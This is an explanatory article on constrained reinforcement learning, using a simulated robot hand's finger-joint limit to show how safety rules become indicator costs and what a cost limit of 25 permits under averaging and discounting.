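# Safety as a cost signal: indicator costs for constraint violations in constrained reinforcement learning

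## What is constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score, called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures violations of a safety requirement. The program must then find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a stated limit. Researchers study constrained reinforcement learning mostly on simulated robots and vehicles. Its underlying mathematical model, the Markov decision process, came from operations research in the 1950s.

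### A robot hand and a ball

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands. In one task, the right hand has to grasp a ball that drops near it and throw it to the left hand, which has to catch it and bring it to a target position. A joint at the base of one forefinger, which swings the finger sideways, can move 20 degrees either way, but the safety rule permits only 10.

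Such a task runs in discrete steps. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what follows. Here the program receives 398 numbers at each step: the positions, velocities and forces of the joints, readings from the fingertips, and the position and motion of the ball relative to its target. An *action* is the program's response, here 40 numbers, one for each of the 20 driven joints in each hand. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. It usually gives probabilities, so the same state can lead to different movements. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the drop of the ball to the end.

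The reward at each step depends on the distance d between ball and target and on the difference q between their orientations:

r = exp(−0.2(αd + q))

where α is a constant that sets the weight of distance against orientation. The reward is 1 when the ball sits exactly where it should and falls towards 0 as the ball gets further away. The forefinger does not appear in the formula. A policy trained on this reward alone will splay the finger to its full 20 degrees if that helps with the catch.

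Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the *return*. Many authors weight later rewards less, by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Since the ball falls differently each time and the policy itself involves chance, one policy produces many different returns, and the quantity to maximise is their average, the *expected return*:

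J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

### The constrained problem

The designer adds a cost for the finger that is 1 at every step where its joint is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no cost like this is called an *indicator cost*. Summing and averaging it in the same way as the reward gives J_C(π), the expected total cost of policy π.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, puts the two together. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and the problem reads:

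maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the *cost limit*, which some papers call the threshold or the budget. People, not the learner, choose it. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy is *feasible* if each of its expected summed costs stays within its limit, and the solution of the CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits expected cost to 25, and there are three policies to choose from. The first has an expected reward of 800 and an expected cost of 60. The second has a reward of 700 and a cost of 20. The third has a reward of 500 and never breaks the safety rule, so its cost is zero. The first policy is infeasible because its cost exceeds the limit. The second is the best of the other two because it has the higher reward, and a CMDP gives no credit for keeping the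 cost further below the limit than necessary. If the limit were zero, the third policy would be the solution because it would be the only feasible one.

### Improving a policy from sampled episodes

Nobody can compute J_R exactly for a task like this, since that would take a complete model of how a ball bounces off every fingertip. *Policy-gradient* methods make do with samples. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and training repeats a loop. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. For each recorded action it estimates the *advantage* A, meaning how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action in that state. It then shifts θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Leaving the discount aside, the direction of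 the shift is

∇J_R(θ) = E[Σ A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and the program estimates the expectation from its batch. After that it collects fresh episodes with the slightly changed policy and goes round again. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, trained their simpler simulated robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, which makes roughly 330 rounds.

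The loop uses only recorded numbers, so it works just as well with costs in place of rewards, giving a direction in which J_C falls. The cost does not have to vary smoothly with the joint angle, because the formula takes the gradient of the policy's probabilities, not the cost. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at ten degrees can therefore be used, though how much the policy can learn from it is a separate question. The direction that raises the return will often conflict with the direction that lowers the cost, and algorithms for constrained problems differ mainly in how they resolve this conflict.

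### Hard constraints, and two meanings of "soft"

A *hard constraint* must hold at every step, while a *soft constraint* allows some violation. Writers use "soft" for two different kinds of tolerance and seldom say which they mean.

One kind allows some violation on average. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) describes the safety rule by a function h of the state that is positive when the system violates the rule; for the finger, h could be the size of the joint angle minus 10 degrees. The hard version of the problem requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t, from essentially every starting state. The soft version requires only that the expected discounted sum of the violations stay below some number. Because this expectation averages over starting states and episodes, even the best policy for the soft problem can break the rule in particular episodes. By this definition, any CMDP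 with a positive limit is soft. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) chose the default limit in *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, by experiment so that it would be demanding and still leave "some margin of error".

The other way to tolerate violations is to penalise them. In mathematical optimisation generally, a hard constraint is a condition that a solution has to meet, while a soft constraint is a term in the objective that penalises violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses the terms in roughly this way. Its scale runs from hard methods, which keep a system inside a safe set for good once it starts there, to soft methods, which only penalise violations. The soft methods either alter the reward or use a Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that it adjusts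 during training.

A method can be soft in one of these senses but not the other. For example, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update to keep the policy within its cost limit. With a limit of 25, it is soft by allowance because it accepts an average of 25 units of cost per episode, but it is not soft by price because, in the problem it solves, no amount of extra reward makes an average cost of 26 acceptable.

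The reverse case is a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that when costs are never negative, a limit of zero is equivalent to requiring that the agent never enter an unsafe state, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, leaving aside events of probability zero. Since this target allows no violations, Li and colleagues would have to call it hard. Kushwaha and Biron would still classify the method as soft, because only the penalty for violations restrains the policy during training.

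Both words describe the problem to be solved, and the trained policy may not solve it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their constraint hard "at the level of the formulation". Their method learns its safety estimates from data, so they test the resulting policy's safety by experiment, as others do.

The right kind of constraint depends on the consequences of a violation. Kushwaha and Biron reserve hard constraints for cases where a single failure is catastrophic, such as a collision between cars or violating a voltage limit in a power system. They accept soft constraints for exploration in simulation, rules that express preferences, and violations from which the system can recover. A soft constraint seems to suit the forefinger, at least in the simulator, where the joint can travel to 20 degrees and an angle of 12 degrees violates the constraint without damaging the finger.

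### The 2019 proposal

By 2019 researchers had proposed many definitions of safety in reinforcement learning but had not agreed on one. Some had people label states as safe or unsafe and required the agent to avoid the unsafe ones. Others considered an agent safe if it followed human preferences, or if it could always return to any state it had left, so that it could undo any mistake. Papers also used different test environments, which made their methods hard to compare.

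Ray and colleagues at OpenAI proposed standardising on constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for *safe exploration*, the problem of avoiding harm while learning by trial and error. Most successes of reinforcement learning had come in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. The researchers considered the problem urgent because they expected the difficulty of simulating people and other complex systems to push training into the real world.

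Their main argument is that engineers make a system safe by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them, which is the form a constraint takes. A constraint also lets the designer specify the task separately from what is off limits, whereas with a single reward the designer must decide in advance how to weigh one against the other. They rejected the reversibility definition because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They also observed that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the cost limit marks this point. That would justify preferring the policy with a cost of 20 in the example above. The argument is persuasive for something like wear on a joint, but harder to accept for injuries to people, where no number above zero seems a natural limit.

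Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a wrong cost function gives an unsafe agent just as a wrong reward does. Ray and colleagues replied to this objection that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks, because a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. This remained a conjecture, since they wrote all the costs in their experiments by hand.

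They supplied Safety Gym, a suite of 18 simulated environments with safety requirements, each of which reports reward and cost as separate signals, but they did not ask anyone to adopt a particular algorithm. The proposal partly confirmed existing practice, since they already called the CMDP the de facto standard within constrained reinforcement learning. Researchers seem to have kept to it. An overview, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the constrained criterion as the more common definition in recent work, and Li and colleagues still call the CMDP the standard formulation in a paper that aims to avoid its averaging.

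### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

The definition of a CMDP classifies policies as feasible or infeasible, but it does not specify how an agent should behave while learning a feasible one. A robotic hand that starts with random finger movements may go through many infeasible policies first. The statement "the agent satisfies its constraint" can therefore mean two very different things, either that the final policy satisfies it or that every policy during training did.

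Ray and colleagues recommended reporting results for both the finished policy and the training run. For the finished policy, they measure the average return and the average total cost per episode. For the training run, they measure the *cost rate*, which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps. With an indicator cost, this is the share of training steps on which something unsafe happened.

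They used a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a run that averaged exactly the limit throughout training would satisfy the constraint with a cost rate of 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that is 250,000 unsafe steps. These do no harm if the hand trains entirely in a simulator, where only the finished policy matters, but on hardware each one is a real violation. Proponents of the cost rate acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can score the same as a steady one, and that later steps in a long run can average out a bad start.

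The most common kind of learner, the policy-gradient program described above, may be unable to avoid some violations during training because it has no model of the world and discards each batch after use. Ray and colleagues note that such programs "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." For that reason, they considered methods with a memory or a model of the environment more promising. Kushwaha and Biron instead suggest using penalties to shape what the policy learns in training and a hard filter to intercept unsafe actions before the machine carries them out.

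## How is a safety rule turned into a per-step cost?

A rule such as "don't splay the forefinger too far" is too vague for a program to apply. The designer has to turn it into a test with a definite answer at every step, then assign a number to each answer. MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, separates these two tasks. MASA's *Constraints* describes a labelling function that takes the state and returns the set of statements that are true of it, for example "finger out of range". A cost function then maps that set to a number, as MASA's *Cost Function* explains. Most benchmark tasks combine the test and the cost in a single line of code.

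### From one joint to three

Write I(·) for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the hand task from the previous section, which Ji and colleagues call Safety Joint, the cost at step t is

c_t = I(angle₄ ∉ [−10°, 10°])

where angle₄ is the angle of the forefinger's joint 4, the one that swings the finger sideways. The range includes its end points, so an angle of exactly 10 degrees costs nothing. The formula settles several things that the sentence left open. It names one joint of one finger, it treats a swing to the left like a swing to the right, and it makes no exception for a good reason: a finger that strays to save a catch costs as much as one that strays idly.

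A second task, Safety Finger, covers three joints of the same finger. Joint 2, in the middle of the finger, and joint 3, at its base, can each bend from 0 to 90 degrees, but the rule permits only 22.5 to 67.5. (The general specification of the hand gives joint 3 a slightly wider range, from −15 to 90.) Joint 4 keeps its limit of 10 degrees either way. The word "or" joins the three conditions into one cost:

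c_t = I(angle₂ ∉ [22.5°, 67.5°] or angle₃ ∉ [22.5°, 67.5°] or angle₄ ∉ [−10°, 10°])

This rule is much stricter than it looks, because each condition allows half of its joint's travel and so only an eighth of all combinations of the three angles incur no cost. A straight finger breaks the rule, since joints 2 and 3 are then at 0 degrees. The hand therefore has to throw and catch with its forefinger half bent.

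Ji and colleagues report results for 54 navigation and speed-limit tasks but none for the hands, so it remains unclear how hard either finger rule is to satisfy. The two finger costs are still useful as clear examples of how to write a rule.

### Counting steps or measuring degrees

One alternative to the indicator cost is the number of degrees by which joint 4 is outside its ±10° range at each step, max(0, |angle₄| − 10).

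| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of joint 4 | 4° | 9° | 11° | 14° | 9.5° | −12° | |
| Indicator cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Excess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The indicator cost is the same at 11, 14 and 20 degrees. The excess increases with severity, but its sum doesn't show how long the finger was out of range, because a total of 7 could come from one step at 17 degrees or seven steps at 11. Both costs are zero at 4 degrees and at 9.5, so neither registers a near miss. Neither cost depends on how fast the joint was moving or how hard the finger was pressing on something, which might matter more for wear than the angle does.

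The two costs can also disagree about which of two policies is safer. A finger that spends four steps at 11 degrees has an indicator total of 4 and an excess of 4, while one that swings once to the full 20 degrees has an indicator total of 1 and an excess of 10. The indicator is probably the better measure if the concern is a tendon that frays with time spent out of position. The excess is better for a part that snaps under a large deflection, and squaring it would be better still.

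The excess is a dense cost, which means it varies with the distance from the boundary. A designer who wants near misses to count can start the cost earlier, say at 8 degrees, so that 9.5 degrees costs 1.5. This changes the rule, and the cost limit has to change too, because the sum is now in degrees instead of steps. A dense cost may also be easier to learn from.

Ji and colleagues object to indicator costs in general. Safety Gym, the 2019 suite, computes graded costs but by default replaces every positive value with 1. They argue that this discards information, because a robot that nudges a vase violates the constraint less than one that sends it flying, and should receive a lower cost. The objection seems right for vases, but it is odd that their own finger tasks use only indicator costs.

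### Obstacles and speed limits

The same pattern appears throughout the navigation tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press a button in a cluttered arena. Ray and colleagues provided five kinds of thing to avoid:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground with no physical substance
- vases, fragile blocks that the robot must not touch or move
- pillars, which are rigid and fixed
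- buttons, of which only the highlighted one is the right one to press
- gremlins, objects that move about quickly.

Each kind has an indicator cost by default. The hazard test compares positions, as the finger test compares angles, while the vase and pillar tests check for contact.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, distinguishes constraints that a robot can trespass on from those it can't. A robot can drive through a hazard without any change in its motion, so the cost is the only sign that anything went wrong. A pillar stops the robot, so the robot has a reason to go around it even without a cost. The forefinger's 10-degree limit is like a hazard, because nothing in the simulated joint resists movement until the mechanical stop at 20 degrees.

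The cost can leave out collisions that a person watching the robot would count. In the easier of the two constrained versions of the Goal task, the arena contains one vase, and hitting it adds nothing to the cost. Safety-Gymnasium kept this arrangement, which is described in its documentation.

Speed limits are a less tidy case, because the published descriptions disagree. In the main text of their paper, Ji and colleagues write that the cost is the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity in the plane, √(v_x² + v_y²), which is simply its speed. Their appendix instead compares the speed with a limit:

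c_t = I(v > v_limit)

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* has the same comparison.

The reported results also fit an indicator cost. A standard policy-gradient program trained on reward alone had an average total cost of 944 with the four-legged Ant robot and 960 with the Humanoid. No speed-limit task produced a total above 1,000, the most an indicator could reach in an episode of the usual 1,000 steps. If the cost were the speed itself, the tests' limit of 25 would hold a robot to an average of 0.025 metres per second over such an episode, which is close to standing still. Yet robots that met the limit still earned roughly half of the unconstrained reward for running. The main text's definition is almost certainly a slip, but a cost built from it would enforce a very different rule.

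The documentation sets v_limit, after "extensive experiments", at half the maximum velocity the agent reached once training had converged. The finger ranges are also exactly half of the joints' travel. Round fractions like these make sense for a benchmark, which needs the rule to interfere with the task. They don't come from a study of what breaks a finger or topples a robot, so a designer with a real machine would have to find those limits some other way.

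### One merged cost or one for each joint

Safety Finger reports a single number for three joints. The alternative is to give each joint its own indicator. Here are four steps under both schemes:

| Step | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Separate costs (joints 2, 3, 4) | Merged cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 12° | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 70° | 20° | 12° | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 45° | 45° | 5° | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
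| 4 | 70° | 70° | 5° | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |

The merged cost counts the steps at which anything was wrong, which is 3. The separate costs add up to 6 because step 2 counts three times and step 4 twice. In general, the merged total is at least as large as the largest separate total and at most as large as their sum:

max(J₂, J₃, J₄) ≤ J_merged ≤ J₂ + J₃ + J₄

It reaches the upper end when the violations never coincide and the lower end when every violation coincides with one by the worst joint.

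The choice between one merged cost and a separate cost for each joint affects how the designer should set the limits. A merged limit of 25 guarantees that no joint averages more than 25 steps out of range, but one joint can use the whole allowance. Three separate limits of 25 are looser, because they permit an average of up to 75 steps with some joint out of range. To guarantee a merged total of 25 with separate costs, the designer has to divide the 25 among the joints, which is stricter than necessary if the violations tend to coincide.

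A merged cost also doesn't distinguish one violation from several. At step 2, bringing joint 2 back into range would leave the merged cost at 1, and once joint 4 is out of range, the other two joints can move out of range without raising it. Ji and colleagues criticize Safety Gym's combined cost for this. Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element at each step, and its overall cost can be either their sum or an indicator that any of them is positive. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their experiments, which combined all safety requirements into one constraint.

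Some designers let the user choose which violations count toward the cost. The *reward cost split* in PowerZooJax, a library of power-grid tasks, lists costs such as voltage violation, thermal overload and reserve shortfall, and the learning algorithm receives a single cost made up of the ones the user selects.

Separate costs are the natural choice when the rules differ in importance, because a single limit on a merged cost cannot set a different limit for each rule. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) used five indicator costs, each with its own limit, to train agents on navigation tasks modelled on video games. The limits allowed an agent to spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, 1% above the speed limit, 1% below a minimum energy level, 10% not looking at a marker and 40% off the ground.

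They also found that the extra detail can make learning harder. Agents learned to solve the task under any one of the five constraints, but under all five at once they satisfied the constraints and failed completely at the navigation. Adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, fixed this. For the three joints of one finger, where nobody has a reason to prefer one joint over another, merging seems simpler and better.

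### When the program looks

The cost of a step can depend on the state where the step begins, the action the policy takes, and the state where the step ends. Ji and colleagues define the cost as a function of the current state and the action. GUARD also includes the next state, so a designer can assign a cost based on where the action led.

Suppose the finger is at 9 degrees and an action swings it to 11. If the cost looks at the state before the action, this step is free and the next one costs 1, whatever the hand does next. If it looks at the state afterwards, the charge falls on the step that caused the violation. Over a long run this hardly affects the total. With a cost c(s) that depends on the state alone,

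c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + … = c(s₀) + γ[c(s₁) + γc(s₂) + …]

so the total on the "before" convention is the cost of the starting state plus γ times the total on the "after" convention. If the hand always starts within range and γ is 0.99, the two differ by 1%. The choice has more effect on methods that correct actions one at a time. GUARD includes a "safety layer" that predicts the cost of the next state and replaces the proposed action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is acceptable, and this would be impossible if the cost depended only on where the finger already was.

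Both conventions check the finger only at discrete moments, and the joint keeps moving in between. It could pass 10 degrees just after one check and return just before the next, and no cost would be recorded. One remedy is to record the largest angle reached between checks and test that. Another is to narrow the allowed range. Suppose the joint can turn at most 2 degrees between checks. If it is within 9 degrees at two successive checks, it can't have passed 10 in between, because going out and back would take more than 2 degrees of travel. Testing against 9 degrees therefore catches any movement past 10 degrees, but it also counts some harmless steps as violations. On a physical robot, the margin would also have to cover errors in the angle sensor.

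How often the rule is checked also affects the count. Half a second out of range is 10 steps for a controller that runs 20 times a second and 50 steps for one that runs 100 times a second. A cost limit copied from one system to another without adjustment can become five times as strict or as lax.

### Events, time in violation and the end of an episode

Adding up an indicator that tests the current state gives the number of steps spent out of range. The six angles above contain three such steps but only two excursions, one to 11 and then 14 degrees and another to −12. To count excursions, the cost has to be 1 only when the finger was in range before the action and out of range after it. The costs are then 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, for a total of 2.

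Whether to count steps or events depends on the harm. Counting steps is reasonable for a joint under strain or a robot in a contaminated area. It works poorly for a vase, which might shatter in a contact lasting one step, while a robot that leans gently on a pillar for 50 steps has a cost of 50. If the cost counts only events, the finger can stay out of range for the rest of the episode without adding to the cost, so the cost gives the policy no reason to bring it back.

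Verbal descriptions of a cost often leave unclear whether a violation counts once or at every step it lasts. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a circle but has to stay between two walls. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as arising when the robot crosses a wall from the inside to the outside, which suggests that only the crossing counts. But their formula is I(|x| > x_lim), where x is the robot's position across the arena, and this equals 1 at every step the robot spends beyond the wall. If the robot crosses once and stays outside for 100 steps, the formula gives a total cost of 100, whereas counting only the crossing would give 1.

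Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the episode. A cost computed only from current positions can't apply the rule "Don't break more than one vase" unless the state includes a record of broken vases. In MASA, cost functions have no memory, and a separate constraint monitor keeps counts over the whole episode. Roy and colleagues gave the policy some of this information by adding to its inputs how often each indicator had been 1 so far in the episode and how much time was left.

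A designer can also end the episode at the first violation. The finger in the example would then stop at step 3 with a total cost of 1, and the later angles would never occur. Every episode's total cost would be 0 or 1, so the average would be the share of episodes with a violation, which is easy to interpret. But ending an episode early also changes its total reward. The hand earns a positive reward at every step, so it would lose everything it would have earned afterwards, a penalty that isn't in the cost function. In a task where every step brings a negative reward, stopping early would avoid further negative rewards, and breaking the rule could become the best option. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost separately from the signals that an episode is over, and episodes of its Goal task run for 1,000 steps no matter how many hazards the robot drives through.

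### Rules that require something

The rules so far forbid behaviours. To require one, the designer can invert its indicator. If I is 1 when the agent is looking at the marker, then the cost 1 − I is 1 when it isn't, and "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a 10% limit on this cost. The finger rule already has this form, since its cost is 1 minus an indicator that the joint is in range. For Safety Finger, the inverse of the merged cost is 1 only when all three joints are in range.

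Roy and colleagues recommend inverting the indicator, to 1 − I, instead of flipping the cost's sign. A negative cost acts as a bonus, so an agent that receives one at each step has an incentive to prolong the episode, while an agent that incurs a positive cost at each step has an incentive to finish early. Flipping the sign therefore changes this incentive as well as the behaviour that the designer meant to change. With 1 − I, the cost is still 0 or 1, so any incentive is still to finish early. Roy and colleagues weaken that incentive by limiting the average cost per step instead of the sum, so that an episode doesn't look safer merely because it is short.

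## What does a limit on the summed cost permit?

How strict a cost limit of 25 is depends on the episode length, the discount factor, and what one unit of cost represents. An indicator cost makes it easy to convert the limit into the share of steps that may violate the constraint, but a policy can still behave in many different ways within that limit.

### From a sum to a rate

Take an episode with steps 0 to T. Roy and colleagues start from the expected discounted cost:

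J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γ^T c_T]

The average of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1. If the finger is out of range at step 3 in 20% of episodes, then c₃ averages 0.2. Writing p_t for the probability of a violation at step t,

J_C(π) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γ^T p_T

Let Z be the sum of the weights:

Z(γ,T) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T

The numbers γ^t/Z add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Imagine picking one step of an episode at random, step t with probability γ^t/Z, and checking the finger at that step. The chance of finding it out of range is the weighted average of the p_t, and therefore

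J_C(π) = Z(γ,T) × P(violation at the picked step)

The states and actions at steps picked this way follow what Roy and colleagues call the policy's *visitation distribution*. For example, with four steps, γ = 0.9 and violation probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so Z is 3.439 and J_C is 0.405 + 0.729 = 1.134. Dividing J_C by Z gives a rate of 33%. Without discounting, Z is 4, the sum is 1.5 and the rate is 37.5%. This rate is higher because the violations come late, and discounting gives later steps less weight.

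Dividing the limit d by Z gives a limit on this rate. An episode of 1,000 undiscounted steps has Z = 1,000, so a limit of 25 permits violations on 2.5% of steps.

A designer can choose a limit on a rate before training anything. With other costs, the scale is often unknown. Roy and colleagues give the example of Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), who had to train an unconstrained policy to see what costs were typical before setting their limits. A limit of "at most 1% of steps in lava" needs no such run, but someone still has to find out whether any policy can do the task within it. Roy and colleagues changed their own thresholds for a larger and rougher map, allowing 0.1% of steps in lava instead of 1% and requiring the agent to reach its goal in 80% of episodes instead of 99%.

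During training, they drop the discount from the constraint and average the indicator over a batch of recorded steps. Every step then has equal weight, so longer episodes count for more. Suppose one episode has 10 violations in 100 steps and another has none in 900. The violation rate over all steps is 1%, but the average of the two episodes' rates is 5%.

The same reading works for a cost that averages several indicators. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, lets the user measure violations of a joint-range rule in three ways. "Event" is 1 if any violation occurs at a step, "Fraction" is the share of the selected joints that are out of range, and "Excess" is the normalised distance beyond the range. Dividing a summed Fraction cost by Z gives the probability that a randomly picked joint is out of range at a randomly picked step. For three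 joints, a Fraction limit of 25 permits 75 steps with one joint out of range, whereas an Event limit of 25 permits only 25. An Excess cost can't be read as a probability, so its designer must estimate its scale.

### Three policies under one limit

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the cost is an indicator and the limit on its undiscounted sum is 25. All of these policies comply:

| Policy | Violations | Average per episode | Violation rate | Safety probability |
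|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 in every episode | 25 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Occasional | 250 in one episode of ten, none in the rest | 25 | 2.5% | 90% |
| Rare | 1,000 in one episode of forty, none in the rest | 25 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

*SB-TRPO* reports *safety probability*, the share of episodes without any violation, alongside the average cost. The three policies all have different safety probabilities, but the constraint treats them the same, so the choice between them depends on the reward.

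Which of the three policies is safest depends on the harm. If a single violation breaks the hand, the rare policy breaks it in 2.5% of episodes and the steady policy breaks it in every episode. If instead a motor overheats only after a few hundred steps out of position, the steady policy does no damage, and the risk comes from the bad episodes of the other two.

The three safety probabilities come from one formula. If m is the average number of violations in those episodes that have any, then

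safety probability = 1 − J_C/m

For the occasional policy this is 1 − 25/250, or 90%. The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the average cost of an episode with a violation from published results. *SB-TRPO* reports the average cost and the share of episodes without violations for eleven algorithms on seven tasks. On Car Circle, a Lagrangian method called CPPO-PID had an average cost of 27, and 91% of its episodes were free of violations. On Point Push, where a robot pushes a box, PPO-Lagrangian also averaged 27, but only 59% of its episodes were free of violations. An episode with a violation therefore cost about 300 on average in the Car Circle runs and about 66 in the Point Push runs. These figures are rough because each average comes from only five training runs, and one bad run could account for much of the 300. The costs on the two tasks also measure different things.

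The algorithm proposed in *SB-TRPO* had an average cost of 18 on Car Goal. This is well below a limit of 25, but a third of the episodes still contained a violation.

The best policy for a CMDP may even require episodes with different expected costs. In the earlier example, the three policies have expected rewards of 800, 700 and 500 and expected costs of 60, 20 and 0. Under a limit of 25, the best single policy has an expected reward of 700. Suppose the agent instead chooses at random before each episode, using the 800-reward policy with probability 1/8 and the 700-reward policy otherwise. The expected cost is then 60/8 + 20 × 7/8 = 25, exactly the limit, and the expected reward rises to 712.5. The 700-reward policy alone leaves 5 units of the limit unused, which leaves room for an occasional episode with an expected cost of 60. Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process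 always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained one may not.

### The chance of any violation

A small enough limit does say something about individual episodes. Let N be the number of violations in an episode. N is a whole number, so whenever there is a violation at all, N is at least 1. The indicator of "at least one violation" is therefore never larger than N, and taking averages gives

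P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

With no discounting, J_C equals E[N], the expected number of violations per episode. A limit of 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of any violation in an episode to at most 5%, and in 1,000-step episodes it allows an average of one violation per 20,000 steps. The 5% bound is exact when an episode never has more than one violation, such as when the first one ends the episode. If violations come in runs of ten, a policy at this limit has a violation in only 0.5% of episodes, so the limit is ten times as strict as a 5% target requires. Counting each excursion once, instead of counting every step in it, removes most of this extra strictness.

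For a limit of 25 the bound only confirms that a probability is at most 25, which is no help. The same argument does restrict very bad episodes. Since N is at least k whenever an episode has k or more violations,

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k

so a limit of 25 allows at most 10% of episodes to have 250 or more violations and at most 2.5% to have 1,000. The occasional and rare policies sit exactly on these bounds. Authors who want tighter control of bad episodes constrain their probability directly, or the average over the worst of them.

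The analysis so far uses the true expected cost, but a learner has to estimate it from samples. Ray and colleagues trained most of their robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. A batch from the rare policy has a 47% chance of containing no bad episode, which gives an average cost of 0. One bad episode raises the average to 33, and two raise it to 67. The average is never close to the true value of 25, so every batch misleads the learner about how the policy stands against its limit. A limit of 0.05 is even harder to check, because a tester needs 59 episodes in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the chance of a violation in an episode is below 5%.

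### Discounting breaks the bound

With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, to the discounted cost. A policy that breaks the rule at that step in every episode therefore satisfies a limit of 0.05, although its chance of a violation is 100%. The same limit also permits a policy that obeys the rule for 749 steps and then breaks it at each of the remaining 251, because its discounted cost is 0.0495.

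A limit on the discounted cost still bounds the chance of a violation, because every violation in a 1,000-step episode adds at least 0.99^999, or about 0.00004, to that cost. Dividing the expected discounted cost by this minimum gives the bound. But guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of a violation would require a cost limit of about 0.000002, which no one could check from samples.

A discounted limit makes more sense when the length of an episode is uncertain. Suppose an episode has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, whatever the policy does. Step t then happens with probability 0.99^t, and the discounted sum equals the expected number of violations before the episode stops. The original bound holds for such episodes, which last 100 steps on average, but it poorly describes a machine that always runs for 1,000 steps.

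Discounting also changes what a given number permits. Here is a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps:

| Discount factor γ | Z | Permitted rate, d/Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.999 | 632 | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | no restriction |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted cost can't exceed 10, so every policy meets the limit. With γ = 0.99, a policy can obey the rule for the first 138 steps, break it at all of the remaining 862, and still meet the limit.

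It therefore matters which sum an author means, and definitions differ. Ray and colleagues constrain the plain sum over an episode. Ji and colleagues define the constraint on a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, but they report costs of up to 960 per episode, which can only be plain sums because a discount factor of 0.99 would cap them at 100. Xu and colleagues discount the reward but not the cost, and state that a policy's feasibility depends on the undiscounted total. This convention seems best for tasks of fixed length, because it makes the limit a count of violations.

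A learner can still discount future violations when the limit itself is undiscounted. Roy and colleagues compare an undiscounted rate with their limit, but for numerical stability they discount the estimates of future cost that guide the policy. In their smaller environment γ is 0.9, so these estimates give a violation 50 steps ahead 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one, although the limit counts both equally.

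### Where the limit of 25 comes from

The limit of 25 comes from the experiments of Ray and colleagues, who gave no reason for it. In their 1,000-step episodes, it allowed violations on 2.5% of steps. For a robot hand that takes 20 steps a second, that would be 1.25 seconds out of 50. Safety Gym's environments report costs but set no limit, because Ray and colleagues considered that choice the responsibility of the system's human designer.

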